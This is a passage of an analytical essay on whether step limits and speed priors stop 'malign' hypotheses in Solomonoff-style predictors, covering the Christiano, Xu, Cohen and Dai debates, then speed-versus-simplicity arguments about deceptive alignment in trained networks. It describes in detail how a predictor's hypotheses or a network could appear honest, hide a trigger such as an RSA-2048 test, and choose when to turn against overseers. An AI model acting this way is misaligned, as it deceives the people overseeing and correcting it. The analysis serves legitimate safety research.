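| 1,500, 600 | 0% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| 3,000, 600 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 91% |

A network that has inherited the cutoff should switch from predicting the fast program's symbol to predicting the slow program's when the limit rises past the slow program's running time. If its predictions hardly change with the limit, it has either generalized past the cutoff or never learned the slow rule. The first row tests for a preference that does not come from the data, since both programs there finish within every limit and a fixed limit does not favor the faster one. If a network gives the slow program's symbol a probability much lower than 98% in that row, it has a bias of its own, perhaps because the slow rule is harder for it to compute.

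Random sampling would draw too few of these programs, so the experimenter could add many such pairs to the data, with the slow programs 49 times as frequent as the fast ones. Some pairs could be kept out of training to test whether the network has learned a general preference, because it could memorise which symbol follows in the pairs it has seen.

The slow program must also have no fast equivalent, which rules out the counting loop. A wrong prediction suggests a preference for speed only if the network is able to compute the slow rule. Training a copy of the network on the slow programs alone, with no limit that cuts them short, would test whether it can.

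## Simulated agents in the universal prior and what a step limit removes

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior would be dangerous to rely on for important decisions, because much of its weight could end up on programs that compute whole universes in which intelligent beings have evolved and choose the output on purpose. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument, with a list of objections and some rough estimates of size.

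Suppose an AI uses the universal prior M to predict what its camera will record next. The honest hypothesis is a program that computes our universe and reads off the camera's signal. The malign hypothesis is a program that computes some other universe, where simulated agents work out what our camera records and write it wherever the program reads its output. Both programs print the same bits until the AI faces a decision the agents care about, and then the agents write something false. Christiano claims that the second program may well be shorter.

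### Universes from short programs

The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off. A rule sets each cell's next state from the states of its neighbors. Xu uses it to estimate how few bits might specify a universe with agents. People who compete to write short programs have expressed the rule in as little as 6 bytes, in a language suited to it. Xu guesses that an 8-by-8 block of starting cells (8 bytes) could give rise to intelligent life, and adds 2 bytes for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

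Nobody has shown that life would evolve from any of the 2^64 possible blocks of starting cells, and this is the weak point of the argument. Xu cites a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game, but neither comes close to showing evolution. The premise doesn't depend on the Game of Life, though. Our own laws of physics may be simple, and they have produced agents.

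### An output that nobody inside can see

It is less clear how the agents could control what the program prints. On a monotone machine, their universe occupies the work tapes, and the machine never reads its output tape. The agents therefore can't observe what the machine prints, or whether it prints anything, and if they build a beacon, they have no evidence that anything reads it. For every rule that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally short rule prints a 0 in the same situation.

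Christiano answers that the simulated agents don't need to know which machine they are on. The same universe occurs in a vast number of programs that differ only in how they read out bits. Agents who fully understand their physics can list the shortest reading rules and take control of the places those rules read. In the Game of Life, for instance, the cells that were on at the start are easier to specify than most others, and copying a cell's value is simpler than inverting it. A program that inverts the bits prints nonsense, and the first few observations rule it out, but the agents only need some programs to read the bits correctly. Most reading rules will miss their message, but the correct hypothesis has the same difficulty, because hardly any of the ways to read bits out of our own universe pick out one particular camera. This seems to meet the objection, provided that the rules the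 agents can control are simpler than the one that picks out the camera.

Some of the simplest rules are useless to the agents because they start reading immediately, long before life has evolved. Xu replies that a later start adds little to a program's length, since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, and that the honest program also has to specify a starting time. A program could also wait for a pattern that never occurs naturally, which would let the agents decide when it starts reading.

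Another difficulty is that M is uncomputable, so the agents can't run an exact copy of anyone who uses it. They can only study people who use approximations, and anyone who builds a practical approximation has good reason to favor fast programs. The agents' own slow universe would then have little weight in the predictors they want to influence. One can reply that the agents need only a rough idea of how a predictor works, much as an expert adviser can guess whom a government will trust without simulating the government. But this reply doesn't address how much weight their program has, and how far a preference for speed would reduce that weight is a quantitative question.

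### Motives and timing

The agents would also have to think that simulating other civilizations is worth the resources, which they could use at home. Xu replies that the resources needed are roughly fixed, while the number of universes the agents might influence is large. Reluctance also makes little difference to the prior. If only one such civilization in 1,000 tries, the malign hypothesis needs about ten more bits.

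Civilizations with opposing goals might cancel out each other's influence, but Xu thinks one simple universe would probably outweigh the others for any given decision. If a hundred universes had equal weight, the civilizations in each could act with a probability of 1%, a penalty of less than seven bits.

Cole Wyeth raises a more basic doubt in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He points out that the agents must care a great deal about universes they have no causal contact with, and suspects that this would be a philosophical mistake. He leaves the argument for that to another time.

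Solomonoff's convergence bound limits M's total error, but not when the errors occur. Suppose the malign hypothesis is 50 bits shorter than the honest one. As long as both predict the same bits, it keeps 2^50 times the weight, however much data arrive. When the agents write something false, M has a log-loss of about 50 bits on a single symbol. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, this is well within the bound. The malign hypothesis then has no weight left, but the AI may already have done something irreversible. The bound does offer protection for decisions that people can correct afterwards, because the agents lose weight with each false prediction and can do only limited damage.

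### Which program is shorter

In Christiano's argument, a program that simulates a universe needs no extra code to predict correctly and then switch to false predictions, though a switch written in by a programmer would make the program longer. The switch follows from the goals of agents in the simulated universe, and those goals follow from running it.

The comparison is easier with symbols. Let H be the number of bits the honest program needs for our laws of physics, our starting conditions and the position of the camera. The agents have to choose which streams of data to imitate, and the chance that they choose ours also counts as bits. If they sampled streams from the prior itself, choosing ours would cost H bits and they would have no advantage. But they are interested only in streams that feed into important decisions. If those streams have a share 2^(−g) of the prior, leaving out all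 the others makes ours 2^g times as likely, and choosing it costs only H − g bits. Write c for the bits that specify the agents' universe and the reading rule, plus the chance that they try at all. The effective length of the malign hypothesis is then

$$\ell_{\text{malign}} \approx c + (H - g)$$

It is shorter than the honest one if c is less than g. The complexity of our own universe cancels.

Xu gives two very different estimates of the saving g. In the first, the agents can ignore everyone whose version of M is built on a machine that makes their universe complicated, which Xu guesses leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which leaves perhaps one decision in 1,000. Together these save 30 to 40 bits. If only one stream in a quadrillion feeds any predictor, that saves another 50 bits. The total of 80 to 90 bits is still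 less than the 128 bits for the Game of Life universe, a figure that already assumes a favorable language. But elsewhere Xu supposes that it takes at least a megabyte to specify that someone is using a particular version of M for an important decision. The saving would then be eight million bits, and the agents would win easily. Xu admits that this second estimate may have the reasoning backwards.

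Without simulating any agents, a program could also sample from the prior and keep only the streams that feed important decisions. It would make the same saving and have no motive to deceive anyone. Christiano expects this program to be longer, because describing the prior inside the prior takes more bits than describing a simple universe whose inhabitants work it out. But evolved agents might need just as much overhead to do the same calculation, and neither position has been proved.

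Wyeth at first rejected the whole argument because the agents' program also has to pick out our planet. He changed his mind in part because M does not inherently give more weight to data that reach a computer or a brain. A program could just as well print readings from inside a star. The honest hypothesis needs extra bits to exclude such places, but the agents' program does not, because the agents care only about decision makers. Wyeth is unsure whether this saves more bits than it takes to specify the agents' physics.

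A version by Wei Dai, which Wyeth quotes, shortens the program that contains the agents. Dai gives their universe the same laws as ours but different starting conditions, so both programs contain the laws only once. The agents then run a trillion simulations of our planet, each with about the same weight as the original, which adds up to an advantage of about 40 bits. A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that running a trillion simulations doesn't multiply a civilization's weight by a trillion. The objection seems right in general, because picking out one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits. Dai's version works only if the directions to each simulation are about as short as the directions to the real planet, which he doesn't show.

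Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that M is probably not malign in practice. One of his reasons is that the agents' program must also specify when they intervene. Few moments have short descriptions, so hypotheses that predict an intervention lose weight as time passes without one. He adds that this happens slowly, and that the worry could persist for many years around important decisions.

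### The premise that needs unlimited time

The first premise is the one that needs unlimited running time. A full description of a civilization would take an enormous number of bits, so a short program can contain one only by starting from something simple and computing everything that follows, until agents have evolved, understood their physics and studied predictors in other universes. M doesn't penalize this computation. The reply about late starting times also needs unlimited running time. The number 10^100 takes few bits to write down, but simulating a universe for 10^100 ticks takes at least that many steps.

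With a limit of 1,000 steps, no program comes close to this. Updating an 8-by-8 Game of Life grid once means checking eight neighbors for each of 64 cells, which takes 512 steps at one step per check. The limit would stop the program before it finished the second update. A BrainPhoque program would need far more steps because its pointer moves one cell at a time. Even Bloem's highest limit, 250,000 steps, allows at most 488 updates of this grid.

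The malign hypotheses in Christiano's argument therefore have exactly zero weight in the step-limited prior, at every scale used so far. The sample may still include programs that describe universes and print a few symbols, but the limit stops them before any agents exist. This holds for any values of c and g, which is useful because nobody has been able to settle them.

A step limit stops protecting against simulated agents as soon as it is high enough for a program to finish simulating the history of a universe that contains them. Nobody knows how many steps the fastest such program would need, and a program that runs an agent without simulating a universe might need far fewer.

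### The price of 10^120 steps

A penalty of 1/t, as in S_Kt, never brings a weight down to zero. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. If a program takes one step for each of them, the penalty is

$$\log_2 10^{120} = 120 \times \log_2 10 \approx 399 \text{ bits}$$

or about 50 bytes. Each further factor of ten adds only 3.3 bits.

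The honest hypothesis computes a universe too, so it has a similar penalty. Under S_Kt, the malign hypothesis has an advantage in bits of

$$(\ell_{\text{honest}} - \ell_{\text{malign}}) - \log_2\frac{t_{\text{malign}}}{t_{\text{honest}}}$$

Only the ratio of the two running times matters, so nearly all of the 400 bits cancel. Suppose the honest program has 1,000 bits and takes 10^120 steps, while the malign one has 950 bits and takes a million times as long.

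| Prior | Cost of the honest hypothesis | Cost of the malign hypothesis | Malign advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1,000 bits | 950 bits | 50 bits |
| S_Kt | 1,399 bits | 1,369 bits | 30 bits |
| S_Fast | 2,399 bits | 2,319 bits | 80 bits |
| Limit of 1,000 steps | Excluded | Excluded | None |

S_Kt reduces the advantage from 50 bits to 30, which still leaves odds of about a billion to one in favor of the malign hypothesis. Schmidhuber's S_Fast increases the advantage in this example, because it counts length twice and the malign program is shorter.

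With a 50-bit advantage in length, the malign hypothesis would still lose to the honest one under S_Kt if it took more than 2^50, or about 10^15, times as long to run. This is quite possible if the agents simulate our universe in full, because their program has to compute that simulation along with everything else in their own universe. The speed penalty outweighs the advantage in length if the simulation accounts for less than one part in 10^15 of the total computation. Christiano expects the agents to spend only a tiny fraction of their resources on such a project, which supports his argument about their motives but also increases the speed penalty. Xu also thinks a speed prior might favor other programs over universes with agents, because the agents need so long to get started, but warns that a universe with very fast agents could still dominate.

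The figure of 400 bits assumes one step per operation. Our physics is quantum mechanical, and the known methods for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer generally take time exponential in the system's size, so the honest program's penalty could be vastly larger. Agents who simulated our physics exactly would face the same slowdown, so much of this penalty would cancel too, but agents who found a good approximation would avoid the slowdown.

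A speed prior also does little to stop either kind of universe program from outweighing fast, approximate models of the world. Suppose an approximate model loses a thousandth of a bit more per symbol than exact physics does. After 400,000 symbols it has lost 400 more bits, which offsets the whole time penalty for 10^120 steps. An ordinary camera records that much data in well under a second. From then on, if the programs are of similar length, the universe programs have more weight than the approximate model, and the honest and malign ones compete with each other almost as they do under M.

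### What the exclusion is worth

The step limit removes the malign hypothesis by removing every program that computes a universe, including the correct one. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter recommended limiting both the length and the running time of programs anyway. Another objected that such a limit usually rules out our own universe as a hypothesis, because its physics takes so much computation. The first replied that most of science outside particle physics consists of approximations that take less computation, and that these are all a predictor needs.

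Who is right depends on the size of the limit. Grau-Moya and colleagues introduce Solomonoff induction with the example of a program that prints the results of a fluid dynamics simulation. On a coarse grid of 100 by 100 points, updating each point once takes 10,000 steps, ten times the limit in their experiments. No model of the world that could guide an important decision can run in 1,000 steps. The agents in Christiano's argument have a motive to interfere only with predictors that people use for important decisions, so they would have no reason to attack the predictor that this limit protects.

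The case for a cutoff is stronger at a much higher limit. With 10^20 steps, a program could run fairly detailed approximations of weather or traffic, while a history of our universe would still exceed the limit by a factor of 10^100. The predictor would lose exact physics and any rule without a fast approximation, but it would keep much of what makes science useful. Sampling would be a serious obstacle, since 64 million programs at that limit could take more than 10^27 steps in total. A smaller universe than ours might also produce agents within 10^20 steps. The limit would also have to allow models of people, because many important predictions are about what people will decide. A program that predicts a negotiation well may have to reproduce much of the negotiators' reasoning, and it would be hard to choose a limit that allows such a program but excludes every simulated agent with goals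 of its own.

David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the concern depends little on Solomonoff induction and can be supported by a more general argument. If so, a step limit on sampled programs would block Christiano's original route, but a sufficiently capable predictor might still reach the same conclusions by reasoning about simulators without running their universe.

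## Whether agents that reason cheaply survive a speed penalty

A speed penalty weakens Christiano's argument because a program needs an enormous number of steps to evolve a civilization from simple laws. But a program might skip the evolution and instead contain a reasoner that works out in general terms what agents in other universes would want, much as an economist forecasts inflation without simulating every shopper. If the reasoner is short and quick, a penalty on running time does little to lower the program's prior probability.

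### Reasoning about aliens instead of simulating them

Jessica Taylor (2017), in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, raised this objection with an example in which people ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. In the malign hypothesis, aliens keep real planets that resemble Earth, which Taylor calls zoos, and tamper with what the person writes. Taylor doubts that a speed prior would favor the honest hypothesis, even though computing this scenario takes far longer than computing one room. A program need not represent the zoo if it can estimate the probability that Earth is in one, using something like a logical inductor (an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements). Taylor writes that such reasoning "can be both compact and efficient", but gives no figure for its length or running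 time.

A commenter objected that the reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to find out which bits they choose. The commenter also couldn't see how an Earth under alien control could have more weight than an Earth without it, unless the weights of many possible zoos added up. The replies addressed a different part of the comment.

Predicting the exact message of one particular civilization would take many steps, but the hypothesis doesn't have to be right about the aliens. It only has to predict our data, as the honest hypothesis does, until it starts making false predictions. The harm from those predictions doesn't depend on whether any real civilization would have chosen the same bits. The program does have to plan an output that serves some goal, but that could take far fewer steps than simulating the history of a civilization.

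In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that a reasoner can't predict any one universe in detail, but it might estimate which simple universes produce civilizations and what those civilizations tend to want. Kosoy calls this metacosmology. A predictor is open to the attack if it can do metacosmology, prefers simple explanations and states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. Kosoy concludes that speed priors and neural networks are vulnerable too, since every powerful predictor prefers simple explanations.

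Kosoy calls this picture informal, and it includes no running times. Another commenter doubted that metacosmology could make anyone 95% sure of being in a simulation, and asked why a smart program would believe it was in one if smart people don't believe they are. Kosoy answered that the conclusion depends on who is reasoning, because simulators have a motive to target a powerful predictor but little motive to target a milkmaid.

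### A penalty on every step

Michael Cohen, Christiano and Wei Dai argued about this at length in March 2019, after Cohen posted a draft of *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) and offered cash prizes for criticism. The draft described an AI that works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to earn reward only until the door opens, which ends the episode. The AI plans with the single hypothesis that has the most weight given its observations. The worry was that this hypothesis might contain a simulated agent.

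Each hypothesis in the draft was a Turing machine that could run for at most t steps per episode. Apart from a small correction to the exponent, its prior weight was

$$w \;\propto\; 2^{-K}\,\beta^{\,t}$$

where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the machine's description, and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.999, the weight halves every 693 steps. This is much harsher than S_Kt. A million steps cost 20 bits under S_Kt and about 1,440 bits under Cohen's penalty.

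Cohen's penalty is closer to a step limit. Suppose a program sampler had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping each program after every step. The average limit would be 1,000 steps, as in the 2024 experiments, and a program that needs t steps would keep about 0.999^t of its weight. The main difference is that Cohen's penalty restarts with each episode, so a longer sequence doesn't increase it.

The draft also relied on what Cohen called the Natural Prior Assumption. In the discussion, he used it to rule out hypotheses that predict well for a while and then turn against the user, arguing that predicting well is simpler than predicting well and then turning. He later renamed it the No Grue Assumption, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented color "grue", which describes things that are green until a certain date and blue afterwards.

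### Why an agent might be shorter than the predictor it runs

Dai objected that simulating quantum physics exactly is exponentially slow, so the honest simulation would get very little weight under a speed penalty. The hypothesis with the most weight might then be a superintelligent alien that predicts the operator using fast approximations it invented, and manipulates the operator at the right moment.

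Cohen answered by comparing two programs. Program A is the fast predictor that the aliens would choose. Program B simulates the aliens, lets them choose A, and runs A until they decide to depart from its predictions. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower and ranks below A. Dai replied that B may still be shorter. A fast predictor of human behavior could take many bits to write down, and an agent with a reason to invent one may take fewer to specify. If β is very close to 1, the extra running time adds almost no penalty, so the shorter program is favored. Cohen later gave this objection the largest prize, $120.

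Dai imagined a robot stranded on a planet without technology and asked for the shortest program that would get it to another star. A program that listed the solution to every problem along the way would be very long. A general intelligence that wants to reach the star would probably be shorter, and many different goals would give it a reason to go.

Christiano's argument compares description lengths. Suppose our physics takes n bits to describe, and a good fast approximation takes N bits, which is far more because it includes many special tricks. A speed prior penalizes the approximation by N bits. Agents given the n-bit description of physics can work out the approximation for themselves, and their calculations add nothing to the program's length.

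Cohen replied that nobody can avoid trading length against speed. There are infinitely many algorithms, and any probability distribution over them has to favor the ones near the start of some list. The agents may have a better list because they have studied the evidence, but a speed prior also improves as evidence comes in. Christiano answered that the agents do more than update on evidence. Once they know the physics, they can judge an approximation by how closely it matches the physics, without waiting for data to test it.

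Christiano's argument seems stronger. Cohen is right that some algorithms must come first, but the order matters a great deal. If N is 10,000, the approximation starts with a weight of about 2^(−10,000) under a prior based on length, but it could be first on a list drawn up by someone who has studied the physics. However, Christiano added that the speed prior also contains programs that do science without any aliens, and these need only about n bits plus a constant.

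### The overhead of a simulated world

Cohen's other defense was that agents inside a simulated world run their predictor on a virtual machine, which is slower than a machine built for that predictor. He was 97% confident that this at least doubles the running time, and 75% confident that having life evolve in a universe causes an egregious slowdown. Dai thought that with a fairly strong penalty, the top hypothesis would involve an AI written directly into the program instead of evolved life. Cohen replied that a general system is always slower at a particular task than a system specialized for it.

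Christiano disagreed, because the program could hand control to whatever code the agents write, which would then run at full speed. Dai pointed out that some machines don't allow this, and Christiano accepted that it depends on the machine. But he said that even on machines that don't, building the predictor's innermost loop into the agent's program would recover almost all of the lost speed. Cohen countered that every built-in part makes the program longer, and that once all the parts are built in, the program is the plain predictor with a turn added, which is longer than the plain predictor. He asked for a specific loop that would be an exception and didn't get one.

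How much the overhead matters depends on the penalty. Doubling the running time adds one bit under S_Kt, but doubling a run of a billion steps adds 1.4 million bits under Cohen's penalty with β at 0.999.

### An honest predictor and an agent, in bits

Suppose the honest hypothesis is a fast predictor with all its tricks hard-coded. It is 10,000 bits long and runs for one billion steps. The agent's program is 3,000 bits long, of which 1,000 describe our physics and 2,000 describe the reasoner and its goals. It takes two billion steps to work out the same predictor and another two billion to run it at half speed. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

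The data cannot separate the two programs until the agent turns. Under S_Kt, the agent's 7,000-bit advantage in length shrinks by only two bits, because its program runs four times as long. Under a penalty like Cohen's that halves the weight every h steps, the agent's lead in bits is

$$(\ell_{\text{honest}} - \ell_{\text{agent}}) - \frac{t_{\text{agent}} - t_{\text{honest}}}{h}$$

| Prior | Cost of the honest predictor | Cost of the agent | Result |
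|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10,000 bits | 3,000 bits | Agent leads by 7,000 |
| S_Kt | 10,030 bits | 3,032 bits | Agent leads by 6,998 |
| S_Fast | 20,030 bits | 6,032 bits | Agent leads by 13,998 |
| Weight halves every 10 million steps | 10,100 bits | 3,400 bits | Agent leads by 6,700 |
| Weight halves every 100,000 steps | 20,000 bits | 43,000 bits | Honest predictor leads by 23,000 |
| Limit of 2 billion steps | 10,000 bits | Excluded | Only the honest predictor counts |
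| Limit of 5 billion steps | 10,000 bits | 3,000 bits | Agent leads by 7,000 |

Under S_Kt, the agent has more weight than the honest predictor because its program is shorter. It would have to run 2^7,000 times as long as the honest predictor to lose that advantage, and no plausible overhead comes near that. Cohen's penalty depends on the number of extra steps instead of the ratio of running times, and the honest predictor has more weight whenever the penalty halves a program's weight at least once every 430,000 steps or so. Under a step limit, the agent's advantage in length doesn't matter, only whether it finishes in time.

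A steep penalty can also favor a crude predictor over an accurate one. If the weight halves every 100,000 steps, a crude predictor of 1,000 bits that runs for a million steps is penalized only 1,010 bits. It keeps more weight than the accurate one until its mistakes have added about 19,000 bits of log-loss. Cohen accepted this because an AI with too strong a penalty would be useless but not dangerous, and he suggested starting with such a penalty and gradually weakening it. Dai objected that nobody knows how wide the range of safe and useful settings is, or whether there is one, and that if weakening the penalty too far is dangerous, trial and error is no way to find out. Dai also noted that even a strong penalty only delays the slower hypotheses, because it stays the same from episode to episode while the benefit of accuracy keeps growing.

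### A researcher without goals

The table leaves out the program in Christiano's complication, which does the same science as the agent but has no goals. Suppose the goals take up 50 of the agent's 3,000 bits. The program without them has 2,950 bits and takes about as long to run, so it beats the agent by 50 bits under M and S_Kt. This argument applies the Natural Prior Assumption to researchers, and it is Cohen's best answer to the objection.

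It assumes that one can remove the goals and still have a good researcher. Perhaps a good researcher takes the least code or computation when it has a goal, as with Dai's robot. Christiano asked Cohen for a search procedure that would be shorter or faster than every goal-directed agent. Cohen had no particular algorithm in mind, but expected a powerful heuristic search to qualify, because the algorithms most useful to people tend to have short descriptions. If the shortest researcher without goals is 50 bits longer than the shortest agent, a length penalty favors the agent by 50 bits.

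A speed penalty can't separate the two programs, because they do the same research in about the same time. The outcome depends on a small difference in their lengths, which nobody knows how to calculate. Dai said during the exchange that informal reasoning like this can hardly support a trustworthy conclusion, which seems a fair criticism of both sides.

Christiano thought the only good arguments for the honest side apply where running time counts and length doesn't. He considers one such case in *Open question* (2018), where he asks whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain a hidden agent, which he calls a daemon. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which does one operation per input. Two billion steps of deliberation would take at least two billion gates, while 10,000 bits of ready-made tricks would take about 10,000. The smallest circuit should therefore contain the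 agent's conclusions without the reasoning that led to them, except where the reasoning depends on the input. According to Taylor, Christiano thinks neural networks are probably safe for a similar reason if every operation has its own parameters.

A fixed step limit offers no such protection. It does not penalize running time below the limit, so the reasoner can deliberate without penalty and still benefit from being short.

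### Cohen's one-in-five estimate

Christiano also found a loophole in the draft's prior, which penalized steps taken during an episode but not the time needed to write out the machine's description beforehand. If an honest simulation takes 10^15 steps per episode and β is 0.999, the penalty is 1.4 trillion bits. A program could avoid this penalty by computing the physics in advance for the first N episodes and every possible sequence of actions and observations, then storing the results in a table. It would need only a short description of some large N. Christiano calculated that the penalty would have no real effect until the number of episodes exceeded roughly the busy beaver number BB(10^12). He thought agents would probably take over well before that.

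Cohen conceded the point. He put the chance that agents dominate the draft's prior at some finite time at "maybe 1/5", which he called very high for all intents and purposes. He didn't put it higher because he still found the Natural Prior Assumption fairly plausible, and because his AI uses only the top hypothesis. If it used a weighted mixture, hypotheses containing agents might gain control with a combined share of a tenth or even a fiftieth, whereas now a single one of them has to rank above every honest hypothesis. Christiano didn't see how this helped, since the same argument suggests that the top hypothesis would itself contain an agent. The estimate is about one flawed prior in one design, so it is only weak evidence about speed priors in general.

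Cohen suggested penalizing preparation time too, at a twentieth of the rate. But the published version drops the time penalty and penalizes memory instead. Cohen and colleagues multiply a hypothesis's weight by β for each memory cell it may use during an episode, and let it compute without limit between episodes. The safety proof now relies on a Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any accurate hypothesis in which the AI could raise its current reward by affecting the world outside the room needs more memory than the true hypothesis. As evidence, they report that successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments.

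The proof shows that, with a strong enough penalty, the AI will probably stop using such hypotheses after some unknown number of episodes. It doesn't cover the episodes before that, when a simulated agent could still do harm. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, trace their prior to the time-limited ones of Levin, Schmidhuber, and Filan and colleagues, but write that their safety result requires a limit on memory. The new prior doesn't penalize a reasoner for thinking between episodes, so it doesn't advance the question about speed beyond the 2019 exchange.

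### How many steps a reasoner needs

Program sampling doesn't have the loophole that Christiano found, because the step limit counts every step from the start of the program. A reasoner has to deliberate, predict and print within the same s steps. None of the participants in these discussions estimated how large s must be for a compact reasoner to fit, and there seems to be no such estimate anywhere.

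A program almost certainly needs far more than 1,000 steps to reason about other universes. Even the largest Transformer in the 2024 experiments comes nowhere near doing this. At one step per multiplication, 1,000 steps would cover a five-thousandth of the work that Transformer does to predict one symbol, and Bloem's highest limit of 250,000 steps would cover a twentieth. Memory is also limited, since BrainPhoque's 200 cells hold only about 100 bytes.

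At the other end, a language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 10^11 multiplications for each token it writes, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 10^15, far fewer than the 10^120 steps for simulating a universe. But the model is a much longer program than the universe simulation, because its parameters take up hundreds of billions of bits. A short program would have to learn what the model knows during its own run, and training today's largest models takes more than 10^25 operations. A better design might need far fewer bits or operations, so these figures aren't lower bounds. Taylor's objection needs a program that is both short and fast, and nobody has produced one or shown that none exists.

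If such an agent does exist, a step limit can still exclude it while admitting the predictor it would choose, because the agent has to find the predictor and then run it. In the example above, any limit from one billion up to just under four billion steps admits the honest predictor and excludes the agent. Cohen proposed something similar for his own AI, in which he would have raised the number of steps that a hypothesis must use a little each episode until performance reached human level. He assumed that a malign hypothesis takes longer than its honest counterpart by at least some constant factor. For program sampling, one could raise the limit in stages and stop when the predictions are good enough. Fourfold increases would be small enough in the example, but if the agent were only 1% slower than the predictor, the increases could be no larger than 1%. Nobody knows the real factor. Kosoy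 considers any defense that relies on too little reasoning power very dangerous, because it fails as systems become more capable.

At present, samples are too small to include such programs, whatever the step limit. The 2024 experiments used 64 million sequences, or about 2^26 draws, so a particular program much longer than 26 bits will almost certainly never come up. The agent is 3,000 bits long and the predictor 10,000. Such long programs are more likely to appear when programs aren't chosen at random, as in the self-play system of Cowsik and colleagues.

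## Speed arguments against deceptive alignment in trained networks

Deceptive alignment concerns the trained network itself, whereas simulated agents belong to a hypothesis about the data. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defines it as a model looking aligned in training because it is actively trying to, as a means to some other end. This is narrower than dishonesty. For example, a language model that has read the same bug many times may reproduce it even though it could write the correct code, but it has no further aim in doing so.

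An honest network and a deceptive one can behave identically in training, so no test score distinguishes them. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In Hubinger's example, a network learns to distinguish blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Classifying by color or by shape would fit the training data equally well, but when someone swaps the colors, the network classifies by color.

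According to the speed argument, if training penalizes computation, it should favor an honest network over a deceptive one that performs equally well. Both have to work out how to do the task, but the deceptive network also has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that doing the task well now will serve that goal later. This takes computation that the honest network doesn't need.

Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *Open question*, suggesting that the smallest circuit for a task would keep an agent's conclusions without its deliberation. The intuition is hard to prove, because the natural proof would build a smaller honest circuit from any deceptive one, and no efficient procedure can find the honest part of a cryptographically scrambled circuit. Christiano also thought the question had little practical importance in itself, because almost all realistic learning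 methods strongly favor simplicity as well.

### Storing a goal or working it out again

A speed argument about real networks therefore has to cover cases where speed and simplicity conflict. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post from April 2022, treats networks as programs and compares three of them. An honest program stores a good approximation of the goal that training rewards, and pursues it. One deceptive program stores only a very simple goal of its own, so in every episode it has to work out that it must pass training first and what training rewards. The other stores both goals and a test for whether training is over. The test might look for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number nobody knows how to factor, so that nothing in training could trigger it.

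The post gives no figures, so the ones below are only illustrative. They leave out the length and running time that all three programs share.

| Program | Extra length | Extra steps | Cost if 100 steps count as one bit | Cost if 10 steps count as one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, stores the rewarded goal | 300 bits | 0 | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Deceptive, works out the rewarded goal | 20 bits | 5,000 | 70 bits | 520 bits |
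| Deceptive, stores both goals and a test | 370 bits | 100 | 371 bits | 380 bits |

The program with the test is both longer and slower than the honest program, so it scores worse no matter how length is weighed against running time. The program that works out the rewarded goal is shorter than the honest program but slower. In this example, the honest program scores better than that one only if one bit of length counts for less than about 18 steps of running time.

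S_Kt penalizes only the logarithm of the running time, so it is far too weak to outweigh the deceptive program's advantage in length. If the shared part runs for a million steps, the deceptive program's extra 5,000 steps add only 0.007 bits, while the program is 280 bits shorter. For the argument to work here, the penalty must grow steeply and in proportion to the number of steps.

According to the post, storing a fact probably takes less computation than deriving it in most realistic cases, because a search has to consider wrong candidates. Its evidence comes from chess, where making up for a few years of better heuristics takes an exponential increase in computing power. The post describes this as a vague intuition and contains a request for others to look for better evidence.

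One commenter objected that a competent optimizer works out what training rewards almost as part of doing the task, so working it out takes hardly any extra time. Another replied that an honest program could save space in the same way, by storing only the goal of finding out what people want and doing it. A customer service bot with this goal sees that people want cordial service and provides it. A bot that wants to make paperclips has to see the same thing, but it must first conclude that it can't make many paperclips yet and should please its overseers for now. The reply seems right about speed, but it doesn't settle whether "do what people want" takes more bits to specify than "make paperclips".

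### Why a deceptive network might be simpler

Hubinger thinks simplicity favors deceptive networks. He assumes that any network able to do a complex task well needs a model of the world and a general method for pursuing goals, so the candidates differ mainly in their goals. An honest network can contain either a full description of what people want or a pointer to that description in its model of the world. The pointer has to be exact. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but its pointer is to the first thing it sees, not to its mother. Whether the network uses a description or a pointer, the number of bits needed grows with the complexity of what people want. A deceptive network can have any long-term goal, so its goal can be simple even when the task is complex.

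Hubinger accepts that the deceptive network is slower, because it works out what people want while running instead of storing this in its weights. Whether the bias toward simplicity or the bias toward speed wins depends on the size of the gap. If training favors deception by 10 bits, combining several networks might be enough to correct it, whereas 10,000 bits might require a different way of training. He doesn't know which figure is closer, but his best guess is that training favors deception by default.

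Joe Carlsmith takes a different view of this trade-off in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He warns that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what has to be simple and how training selects for it. He also argues that a network that already represents concepts such as "what humans would approve of" should need very little added complexity to make one of them its goal, so choosing a simpler goal would barely reduce the network's complexity.

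On the other side, he counts the reasoning that deception requires. A network has to decide to play along in training, which may be easy. It also has to keep checking whether to act against its overseers yet, which is harder if they set traps. Waiting too long may help people remove its opportunities to act, and spending too much effort on checking makes it worse at its task. Sabotage during training would require still more reasoning, since the network would have to hide what it did, but a deceptive network doesn't need to sabotage anything during training.

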